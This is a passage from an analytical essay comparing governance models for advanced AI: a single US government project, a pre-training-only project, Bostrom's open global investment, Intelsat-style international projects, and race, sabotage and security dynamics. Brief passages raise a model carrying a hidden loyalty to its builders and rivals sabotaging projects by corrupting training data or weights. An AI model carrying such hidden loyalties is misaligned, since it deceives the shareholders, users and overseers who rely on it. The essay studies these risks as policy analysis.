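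Slower progress might be a benefit. One commenter thought the most important effect of centralising would be much slower growth in AI capabilities. Davidson called this a reasonable argument for a single project, since it could allow more time to solve the control problem. But he did not want bureaucracy to cause the delay, because bureaucracy would also make people less competent at reducing the risks.

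Suppose poor management doubles the time needed to build a dangerous system but also halves the speed of safety research. The project then reaches the dangerous point two years later, with no more safety work done than if it had been well managed. The delay helps only if people outside the project use the extra time well, or if poor management slows safety research less than the rest of the work. A deliberate pause, in which safety researchers keep working at full speed, would be much more useful.

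### A project that only pre-trains models

One proposal from the discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* is meant to keep the safety benefits of a single project while giving it much less power. It relies on developers building a model in stages. They first pre-train the model on a huge amount of data, which gives it general abilities. They then adapt it through further training, connect it to other software and turn it into products.

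A single "Pre-Training Project" would pre-train the models and test them for catastrophic risks. It could train them further only where this work required it, for example to build AI agents that help with the research. More than five companies would adapt the models, sell them to the public and test them for particular uses. The law would ban the project from all other activities, and outsiders would monitor it closely.

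The project could not charge customers monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying, and the public could choose between competing products. Nobody else in the West could increase the effective computing power used in pre-training, so Western developers would not race one another at that stage. The state would not necessarily have to own the project, since the design concerns what the project may do rather than who owns it.

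The proposal's author admitted that more work was needed to find out whether the limits would hold, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. The project would still have the best models before anyone else, and its AI agents could help build the next ones. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that someone could insert a hidden loyalty into a model under these conditions. Every company that used the model might then pass that loyalty on to its customers. Companies that depended on the project for their models might also hesitate to criticise it.

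Even with a ban on rival pre-training, companies could also compete to make their versions of a model more powerful, and neglect safety in the process, if later training adds a great deal to its abilities. Extending the ban to that training would give the central project more of the power that the design is meant to take away from it.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest another arrangement, in which several developers remain but each needs permission from a central body before training a much more capable model. The body would not build models itself, so it could halt a dangerous race without gaining a monopoly on the technology. However, a president who controlled its decisions could still favour one company over another.

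## The case for spreading ownership across countries

Nearly every arrangement described so far would leave advanced AI under the institutions of one country, whether a president, a public commission or a regulator made the final decisions. Open global investment (OGI) would instead spread ownership of advanced AI companies around the world. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes current arrangements as an imperfect version of this model. He is not strongly convinced that OGI is the best option, but wants people to compare it with plans for a Manhattan Project or an international laboratory. If OGI is a good model, governments should avoid moving away from it, especially through nationalisation.

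### How open global investment would work

In Bostrom's fullest example, a single American company called AGI Corp sells shares worldwide to individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments. Even rivals of the United States could buy them, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. There could also be several such companies, and Bostrom does not favor either version.

The company might issue three classes of share, all of which would earn profits. A class A share would carry one vote, a class B share 10 votes and a class C share 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and founders or other important parties might receive class C shares.

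Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration, and he would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. But if 89 percent of the shares were class A, 10 percent class B and 1 percent class C, these numbers would give the class C holders 84 percent of the votes. Millions of people could therefore own most of the company and still have almost no say in what it did.

The American government, as host, would keep its ordinary powers over the company. It could block a product, halt the development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards, and vet staff to keep out spies. It could also tax the company and buy some of its shares. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

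In the single-company version, the government would also help AGI Corp get far ahead, for example by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. This would create much the same monopoly that Hadshar and Davidson fear, with private owners in place of the state.

Bostrom thinks the model has an advantage over a government project because the company could decline to build a dangerous system and the government could forbid it. In a government project, only the government would have to approve. But a second veto is valuable only if the company and the government are independent of each other. A company that fears losing government support might not refuse a request, and a government that relies on the company's taxes may be slow to forbid a product.

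Very fast progress would make that independence harder to keep. Like Aschenbrenner, Bostrom thinks ordinary rule-making could not keep up with an intelligence explosion, so officials might have to work inside the company or join it in a public-private partnership. He acknowledges this could amount to soft nationalisation. An early intelligence explosion would therefore bring his model closer to the government control it is meant to avoid.

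### Bostrom's three reasons

Bostrom argues that courts, laws and long-standing customs already support property rights. A new body designed for AGI would have none of these, and would face its first serious test when the stakes were highest.

He also wants powerful people to have a reason to protect the arrangement. Politicians and wealthy investors who owned shares would lose money if a government seized the company. Foreign governments could share in the profits and decisions of an American project, which might make them less inclined to race against or sabotage it. Profits would also reach more countries than under a project owned by one state.

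His last reason is that OGI would be easier to set up than the alternatives. The companies already exist, their owners would probably prefer OGI to a takeover, and private investors could provide most of the money. A treaty might take years to negotiate, which would be too slow if AGI were close.

The effect on foreign rivals is the most doubtful of these benefits. Under OGI the US government could still stop the company from selling its best AI abroad. The Fable 5 order briefly did much the same, and foreign shareholders would have lost access to the model even though they kept their shares. Dividends would do little to reassure a country worried about its military security. Bostrom concedes that shares would not persuade China to abandon its own projects. He thinks they might make such projects a little smaller or less urgent, and might persuade a rival to stand aside if everyone could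 see that racing was extremely dangerous.

### Protecting shareholders from the host government

Foreign investors would have to believe that the United States would leave their shares alone after AGI made them enormously valuable. Bostrom suggests several ways to reassure them, which a company could combine.

The simplest option is for political leaders to make a public pledge and repeat it from time to time. A pledge is easy to make and just as easy for a later government to drop.

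A treaty is more formal, but if Congress later passes a statute that contradicts it, American courts follow the statute and offer the other countries no legal remedy. Less formal agreements are even weaker. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that the United States and Britain would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the Second World War. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off with the McMahon Act, and the British built their own bomb at great expense.

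Bostrom therefore puts more trust in the Fifth Amendment, which protects foreign shareholders as well as American ones. But it guarantees them only compensation. Bostrom himself gives the example of the Black Hills of South Dakota, which an 1868 treaty guaranteed to the Sioux. The US military seized the land in 1876 and 1877 after the discovery of gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal and awarded $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back. A foreign state that had bought AI shares to gain influence could likewise end up with only money, many years late. In a security crisis, the government could also use its emergency powers to freeze foreigners' shares.

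The company could keep some data centres and model weights abroad, so that a seizure at home would not capture everything. This conflicts with the security argument for a government project, since every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. The US government could also use export controls to stop the weights from leaving the country. Publishing technical information is another possible protection.

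The remaining political protection is influential shareholders. Mining and oil companies do something similar in countries with unreliable courts by inviting prominent local families to invest alongside them. Wealthy Americans with shares in AGI Corp would probably fight a full nationalisation. But they would have much less reason to fight a law that forced only foreigners to sell, and some might welcome the chance to buy those shares cheaply.

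### Data centres that need foreign approval

Bostrom's most unusual proposal would let other countries switch off American data centres. Each country would hold a cryptographic key, a secret number used to sign messages so that nobody else can forge them. The data centres would run only while enough countries regularly sent signed approvals.

If nine countries own the project together and at least six must approve its operation each month, the data centres keep running even if three refuse. If any four refuse, the data centres stop, so no country can halt the project alone.

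If a system with *M* keys needs *N* approvals, *M* − *N* + 1 refusals will stop it. Bostrom suggests letting any two-thirds of the countries halt the work. With nine countries, that means six refusals, so the data centres would need only four approvals to keep running. Requiring six approvals instead protects foreign investors better, because the United States must keep more countries satisfied, but it also makes it easier for a small group to hold up the project until it wins an unrelated concession.

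The US government could defeat the device. It would control the buildings, so its engineers could try to remove the part that checks the messages, or copy the model weights to machines without it. To prevent this, the check would have to be built deep into nearly all the powerful chips in the country. Even then, a government that seized the company just after the monthly approvals arrived would have several weeks to find a way around the check.

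Pressuring the countries that hold the keys might be easier. If six approvals were needed, the United States would have to win over or threaten only six of the nine countries, and many of the likely key holders depend on it for trade or military protection. Its intelligence agencies might also steal the keys.

The switch is therefore more likely to delay a seizure than to prevent one. A delay could be useful if it exposed a secret takeover or gave courts time to act. It would be much less useful if the company's AI had already given the government a decisive military lead.

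### Which arrangement is more unequal?

Bostrom argues that an American public project would be public only for Americans, who make up about 4.2 percent of humanity. The other 95.8 percent would own none of it and have no vote. He makes this point in reply to the common assumption that a public project would be fairer than a private company.

He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It is based on a curve showing the share of the total that the poorest 10 percent own, then the poorest 20 percent, and so on. If *B* is the area under that curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2*B*.

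If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the Lorenz curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8 percent of humanity and then rise in a straight line to the top. The triangle under it would have an area of ½ × 0.042, or 0.021, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.958. Bostrom rounds this to 0.96. The figure for world wealth is about 0.89. He estimates that share ownership is somewhat more unequal, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and concludes that ownership of the American project would be less equal than share ownership.

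The ranking reverses if the measure is how much the people at the top hold. Americans are about 4.2 percent of humanity, so if they owned an American project equally, the best-placed 1 percent of humanity would hold 1 ÷ 4.2, or about 24 percent of it. The richest 1 percent already own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger share of its stocks.

| Measure | US project owned equally by all Americans | Worldwide ownership |
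|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.96 | 0.90 to 0.92 for shares (estimate) |
| Held by the top 1 percent of humanity | About 24 percent | Nearly half of all wealth |
| Held by people outside the United States | Nothing | A substantial part |

Both measures are valid but they rank the two arrangements differently, so Bostrom's comparison cannot show that OGI is fairer overall. The Gini coefficient is high for the American project because that project leaves so many people out, while the top share is high for worldwide ownership because a few people own so much. People concerned mainly with who receives the money have reason to prefer the Gini coefficient, but the top share is more relevant to those who fear that a small group will control AI.

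Both sides of the comparison also rest on generous assumptions. Americans would not have equal influence over a national project, as Bostrom points out, especially a secret one. AI shares, in turn, are unlikely to be spread as widely as shares in general, because founders, employees and early investors start with so many. Share classes with different voting rights could concentrate control much more than profits.

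Bostrom adds that governments would tax AI profits and spend the money on people who own no shares. That would reduce inequality, but he notes elsewhere that most of the tax would go to the country where the company is based. An American project could also share its income abroad. Either way, people in poor countries would mostly depend on the generosity of a government they did not elect.

### What oil nationalisations suggest

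If an AI company became extraordinarily profitable, a government would be more tempted to break its promise to leave the company alone, a danger Bostrom recognises. American weapons manufacturers protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts. An AI company would have less of this protection because it would employ few people relative to its value, and it might be blamed for widespread job losses.

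The oil industry offers the best evidence on how governments behave when a private asset suddenly becomes more valuable. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied nationalisations of foreign-owned oil companies worldwide from 1960 to 2006. They found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak.

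The three economists described their method in an earlier article for VoxEU, an economics website. They counted 73 nationalisations from 1960 to 2002, most of them in the 1970s, when oil was expensive. Nationalisations almost disappeared when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s. The economists measured how far the oil price was from its long-term trend, and judged institutions both by the limits on a country's leaders and by how democratic the country was. The result also held when they compared each country with itself at different times, so it does not arise merely because the countries that often nationalise also happen to have weak institutions.

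It is less obvious why a government would seize an oil company when it could raise taxes instead. Foreign companies usually ran the fields more efficiently, so a seizure tended to reduce later income. The economists argue that because nobody can force a government to keep its promises, a government will respect the company's property only while it values the future income more than what it can take at once.

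For example, an oil field might earn $10 billion in a normal year, of which the government takes $6 billion in tax. If the government seized the field, it would gain the company's $4 billion that year but lose $1 billion in every later year because it would manage the field less well. A government that cared about the next six years would lose $6 billion to gain $4 billion, so it would leave the company alone. If the oil price tripled for one year, a seizure would bring in $12 billion for the same $6 billion loss, and the government would be tempted to seize the field.

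Governments can sometimes take control of a company without a formal decree. In December 2006 Shell had to sell a controlling stake in Russia's Sakhalin-2 oil field to the state gas company Gazprom after an environmental agency threatened to withdraw its licence. The following year ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips abandoned multi-billion-dollar investments in Venezuela. A government that wanted control of an AI company could likewise make private ownership so difficult that the owners agreed to sell.

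An AI company differs from an oil field in ways that could make seizure less attractive. Oil stays in the ground when the engineers leave, but an AI model soon falls behind if the researchers who would have built its successor resign. The United States also has stronger courts than most of the countries that seized oil companies. Its leading AI companies are American, whereas the study dealt with foreign owners, though OGI would reduce this last difference somewhat by bringing in more foreign shareholders.

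Superintelligence could remove the main deterrent. If officials believed that the current model was about to win a lasting military advantage, they would care little about losing the company's future products. Losing its human staff would also matter less if AI could do its own research. The oil model therefore implies that investors would be least secure just before or during an intelligence explosion, when keeping OGI's promises would matter most.

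American institutions may also weaken. Guriev and his colleagues found more seizures in the same country when its institutions weakened. Elections may not protect investors as reliably as limits on leaders do. *Democracy and Expropriations* (Christensen, 2010) presents a model in which more political competition raises the risk of expropriation where competition is low or moderate. This prediction does not directly concern a country with highly competitive elections, but voters who resented AI companies could plausibly reward a politician for taking them over.

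### Projects run by several states

Governments could also own an AGI project together, perhaps on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory that built the Large Hadron Collider. Bostrom grants that such a laboratory might be fairer than an American project and easier for other great powers to accept. But it would need enormous public funding and could be slow, and its multinational staff would make secrets hard to keep. CERN can practise open science because a stolen physics result is not dangerous. A joint AGI laboratory would also have a monopoly only if governments agreed to shut down competing projects.

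The other common model is Intelsat, an organisation based in Washington through which many countries built a satellite communications network. Its members invested, earned a return and received votes according to their investment and use of the network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a closer parallel than CERN or the Manhattan Project, because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. Intelsat never had a complete monopoly, since the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival network, Intersputnik.

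Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) turns the idea into a plan. The United States would make most everyday decisions, and other countries would have real influence over a few important ones. This arrangement is meant to be acceptable to Washington while preventing an American president from gaining sole control of superintelligence.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that are important to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would ban frontier training outside the project unless it gave approval.

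The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that obeyed the rules, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Companies could buy some of these shares but would receive no votes.

The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. If states bought all the shares on sale, the nine founders would have 67 percent of the votes, barely above two-thirds, so if one founder objected, the United States would almost certainly need support from countries outside the founding group. The other countries could block a major decision but could not pass one against American wishes.

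Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, possibly with a mathematical method that recovers the weights when enough pieces are combined but reveals nothing from fewer. In the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one contributor noted that the original Intelsat shared all its technical information, but an AGI project could share only some of it.

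These measures address the weakness of treaties in American law by giving other governments a way to act if the United States broke the agreement. Forethought admits that Washington might refuse to accept the switches. As a milder alternative, each founder could own part of the project's computing power and be able to destroy only its own chips. This threat would be weaker, because the United States could keep its own chips running after a dispute.

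Sharing ownership would let Washington split the costs, draw on foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The Netherlands, Japan and other countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold equipment if it tried to build AGI alone. Forethought thinks such threats are much more plausible if governments expect an intelligence explosion, because they would then fear losing all their power. If officials think AI will be only about as important as electricity or the internet, the United States has less reason to give up control. Forethought considers this second outlook more likely.

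The author also has doubts about the whole project, partly because of the risks of bureaucracy and concentrated power. They have grown more hesitant since first writing the plan, because they now expect a milder intelligence explosion and think ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve the control problem. Forethought does not currently plan to continue most of this research.

OGI is quicker to set up and needs less public money than an Intelsat for AGI. Bostrom also thinks private shareholders might defend a company more energetically than officials would defend a treaty. But Forethought's plan guarantees foreign governments a say in a few crucial decisions, whereas OGI gives them only the votes they can buy, which a founder with class C shares could easily outnumber. Bostrom accepts that other countries might find an official partnership more legitimate than an American company,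 and might prefer it because it could shield their profits from American taxes.

### Objections to open global investment

Much of the criticism of Bostrom's paper on the online forum LessWrong concerned the people who already own AI companies. One commenter had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, for fear of adding to the risk of human extinction. The company's value has since grown several hundredfold. The commenter objected that OGI would protect enormous rewards for people who, in their view, had made the world more dangerous.

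Bostrom answered that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still raise taxes on the very rich, for example by adding 10 percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion. Only rates approaching 100 percent would stop the model from working. The wide range between these is disputed. For instance, the share transfer in the Sanders bill is nominally a tax, but foreign investors would hardly feel that the promise made to them had been kept.

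Another commenter pointed out that the people who run a company often benefit more than its other owners, and that the builders of a superintelligence might make it favour them over their shareholders. Bostrom replied that officials also abuse their positions, so the objection counts against OGI only if companies are worse. He thought the answer might depend on who was likely to be in charge. His reply is reasonable as a comparison with a government project, but it doesn't explain how shareholders would be protected from an AI secretly loyal to its builders.

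Wide ownership could also spread the conflict of interest that comes with public stakes. Bostrom wants politicians and wealthy investors to own shares so that they will resist expropriation, but the same incentive could lead them to resist costly safety rules. A commenter described this resistance among existing investors. Limiting share ownership by the officials who write the rules would reduce this problem but would also remove some of the company's defenders.

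When the paper appeared, a commenter objected that ordinary people could hardly buy shares in AGI companies. Anthropic has since sold shares, which partly answers the objection, but the buyers gained little influence over the company.

Critics also asked whether the model could work in China, where courts give investors much weaker protection. Bostrom replied that a Chinese company would count as OGI only if foreign investors had reasonably reliable rights. This clarifies the term, but China, which has the strongest challengers to the American laboratories, still could not offer a convincing version of the model. Foreigners might then own part of the American laboratories but very little of their Chinese competitors.

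The most basic objection came from a commenter who did not want anyone to build AGI, and who would reject even a 1 percent risk of extinction for great benefits. Bostrom agreed that OGI would be the wrong choice for someone who wanted development to stop. He was comparing ways to build AGI, not arguing that anyone should. The choice of model could still affect the speed of development, because new investors give companies more money for chips and research. Another commenter suggested that governments could avoid speeding up development by buying shares only from existing investors, which would give the company no new money.

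## Does a single government project lower the risk of catastrophe?

Aschenbrenner's case for a government project assumes that a merged American developer would use part of its lead to make its system safe. But a merger might do little good if it alarmed China, attracted more determined spies or handed the work to an organisation with a poor safety record.

### Racing at home

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known mathematical model of such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*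 and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Skill matters more when *μ* is large, because the gaps between teams are then usually too wide for a weak team to close by cutting corners. When *μ* is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more capable one.

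The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win is worth *se* to the team, because it replaces a rival's success with its own. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and those wins are now slightly more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

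With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, safety falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The table applies the paper's formulas to these and other cases with *μ* = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
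|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. When all capabilities are known, the strongest team always wins, but a close rival forces it to take risks. Its safety level is Δ/*e*, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the winner's safety is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a government project should have a group tracking its rivals. This could increase the danger, because a report that a rival was close might persuade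 the project's leaders to take more risks.

Extra teams usually increase the risk of disaster, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. A weak team that takes big risks is then unlikely to beat many rivals. With *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

The model gives some support to a national merger. Suppose four American companies and one Chinese developer are racing with an enmity of 0.5, and the US government merges the four. If enmity stays the same, the chance of disaster falls from 60 percent to zero when nobody knows any team's capability, and from 67 to 42 percent when everyone knows everyone's. But the merger could turn a commercial contest into a national one. If enmity doubled to 1, the risk would fall only from 60 to 50 percent in the first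 case and would hardly change in the second. So the benefit of a national merger depends largely on how foreign rivals respond.

In the model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, but only because it has no reason to hurry. A real government might hurry because it wants weapons or faces an election. Teams in the model also choose their safety level only once, so they can't learn from a near miss and slow down.

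The model leaves out some factors that favour keeping several companies. In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, one reader proposed adding a government regulator, which might restrain the American companies without a merger. The discussion also raised the possibility that a system must be safe in some respects to work well, in which case precautions would not always slow a team down.

Competition can even encourage safety. Hadshar and Davidson point out in their Forethought essay that companies may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, or build safer systems if customers can tell the difference. They also note that teams inside a single project might still race one another.

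One reader of the essay gave a different reason to want fewer projects. If a single AI with the wrong goals could do irreparable harm, every project adds another chance of disaster. Five independent projects that each had a 10 percent chance of producing such an AI would have a 41 percent chance of producing at least one. The essay's defenders replied that more projects would also mean more attempts to solve the control problem, and that a badly behaved AI would be less dangerous if powerful, well-behaved ones also existed. The 41 percent figure is also too high if the projects use similar methods, because they would then tend to succeed or fail together. But if attack is much easier than defence, good systems might fail to contain a bad one, and the reader's argument would be strong.

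### Racing abroad

A merger might lengthen the American lead over China by pooling the companies' chips. Hadshar and Davidson doubt this, because China might respond by centralising its own development, perhaps more efficiently. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. If pooling added three months to a six-month lead but China's response took away four, the lead would shrink to five months.

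Politics could also prevent the project from using any lead it had. A government that had set up the project to beat China would find it hard to justify pausing at the most important moment. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would intensify the race with China, though they acknowledge they could be wrong, particularly if China lacks the chips to respond.

One reader argued that China would react much more to America's decision to put all its resources into AGI than to the merger itself. If so, a merger intended to make AI safe might cause little alarm. The reply was that such a project would be different, but was much less likely than one meant to beat China. The Economic and Security Review Commission's call for a programme to race China supports this assessment.

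It is also unclear whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also note that the United States has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a country fully committed to racing would be unlikely to do. Much of the talk about a race comes from American technology companies, which may benefit from it. If China is not racing, an American national project might lead it to start.

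This evidence covers only what China says and does in public, and a secret programme would be designed to leave few signs. But if the US government acted on suspicion alone, it could provoke China into becoming the rival it feared.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude that the assumptions behind the case for racing make racing extremely dangerous. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. Corin Katzke is also one of the two researchers who forecast soft nationalisation.

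If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear forces, China would have reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might then attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with conventional weapons or hacking in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of conflict only if one of three things were true:

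- China did not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States could hide its progress. That would be difficult because the project would use so much electricity, so many chips and so many researchers.
- China thought it had a good chance of winning. It would then have less reason to attack, but the race would be too close for either country to spend time on safety.

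Better security would not necessarily lower the risk of catastrophe. China can keep up if its spies can steal the project's work, but it has more reason to use force if security stops them.

A decisive advantage would probably require a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, because gradual improvement would give other countries time to catch up or intervene. But a sudden jump would also make AI harder to control, because there would be little time to find out whether the methods that controlled the previous system still worked.

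Supporters of a race can answer that it may be unavoidable even if everyone would prefer to stop, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is better described as a trust dilemma, where each side would rather hold back if it believed the other would too. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

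With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. If *p* is that chance, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), and the two are equal when *p* is 1/9.

The score of 2 for racing alone is crucial. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect a lone racer to risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. If racing alone were worth 9, a country would need to think its rival was at least 50% likely to hold back before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and both countries would race. People who trust the American government to control superintelligence and use it well will score racing alone much higher than 2.

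Even a cautious government might race if it did not trust its rival. In another of their examples, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will lose control of the AI if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with national survival would go ahead, although the 10 percent risk would fall on the whole world.

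An agreement that both sides could check would reduce the distrust. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. Inspection might be easier with one state project at a known site than with several companies that train their best models in the data centres they use to serve customers. A single project would also be easier to halt once both sides agreed to stop. Centralisation could therefore make peace with China easier to maintain, though founding the project might make that peace harder to reach.

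Proof that a rival has stopped removes a developer's reason to take risks. The racing model seems to conflict with this because it treats knowledge of rivals as dangerous, but the danger comes from learning that a rival is close, which encourages a developer to take risks.

### Whether rivals would sabotage the project

Rival governments could also stop a project without going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no major power would let a competitor build superintelligence, because it would fear the AI whether or not the competitor could control it. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Under MAIM, each country knows that others will disable its AI project if it tries to dominate them, so none gets close to dominance.

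A rival would probably begin by spying on researchers' messages and devices. It could then secretly damage the training data or the model weights, so that the finished AI performed badly and nobody knew why. If that failed, it could openly use hackers to disrupt a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station. Missile strikes would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI.

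A national project is especially vulnerable to this kind of response. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the US government gathering chips and top researchers in a desert compound that satellites could easily see. They estimate that building the data centres underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still threaten the project. They also expect many of the best researchers to be Chinese citizens, so strict vetting would exclude staff the project needed. They conclude that such a project would typically lead to "extreme escalation".

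Rendall and colleagues are less certain that an attack would come. They find it hard to imagine a country risking war with a nuclear power over activity that looked harmless, and political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close. Cyberattacks might also fail. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Katzke and Futerman cite a simulation game that regularly ended with countries that had fallen behind turning to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about what governments would do, because players do not face the consequences of a real war.

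A foreign government could sabotage a private company's data centre as well as a state-owned one, and Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most companies would be easy. Public ownership changes the risk mainly by sending a clearer signal and creating a single target. China might treat a new OpenAI product as business, but could hardly treat a military-backed national project that way.

Sabotage could make the world safer by delaying a dangerous system, but it is a poor substitute for an agreed pause because an attacker might mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret project, or a country might misread a cyberattack as the beginning of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to reduce these dangers by making clear which projects they would attack and how, placing data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. Governments that did all this would be close to the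 kind of verified agreement that Katzke and Futerman prefer.

### Guarding one site or several

A single project would be easier to guard than several companies, but it would also be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson think its model weights would be harder to steal, but that thieves would try harder and perhaps sooner. They are not sure which effect would be greater.

Their readers disagreed about how to make the comparison. One said it would be fairer to compare a national project with all the companies combined. With the same total resources, the project would have less to defend, since it could check one set of software, while three companies would each have to check their own.

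One objection to a single project is that it would probably employ more people than the laboratories it replaced. Suppose three laboratories employ 100 people each, and the government replaces them with a project of 1,000 people because it wants to beat China. The project has one security system, but more than three times as many people who could make a mistake, accept a bribe or turn out to be a spy. The Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to guard a large workforce. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak and kept its work secret from the American public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

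A second argument was that a merger might alarm China early, leading it to start serious attempts at theft before the project had built strong defences. The critic answered that an early theft would do little harm, because the models would still be fairly weak. Another reader suggested comparing the arrangements when their models were equally capable, whatever the date. On that basis, a single project looked safer. The essay's defenders thought China would still try harder to steal from a national project, because the project's existence would show how much the US government valued AGI. They also doubted that strong security would be ready before the models became dangerous.

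A third criticism was that several companies are only as secure as the weakest of them. If each of five companies had a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 percent. A single project could be four times as likely as any one company to lose its weights and still be slightly safer than all five together. This calculation favours centralisation, but it treats every theft as equally bad. China might get a model that was a year out of date if it stole from the weakest company, but it would get the country's best model if it stole from a national project.

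The essay's defenders replied that what matters is whether security is good enough. They expected that the government could bring between two and five projects up to the fourth of RAND's five security levels, and possibly the fifth. Nobody has tested whether it can, and this is probably the most important question in the exchange. The government does not need to merge five companies for security reasons if it can protect them all properly, but the case for a merger is much stronger if it has enough trained staff and secure buildings for only one.

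Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation is more likely to keep model weights away from terrorists and smaller states than from China. Extra protection deters less capable thieves, but China has the means and a strong reason to keep trying.

### Safety records in other industries

No state is known to have built a frontier model, so nobody can compare the safety of public and private AI developers directly. Other industries offer some indirect evidence.

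Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities in the United States that were subject to the same environmental laws. They examined more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and about 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act. Public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than private ones to break the air pollution rules and 20 percent more likely to commit a serious violation. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations than private ones.

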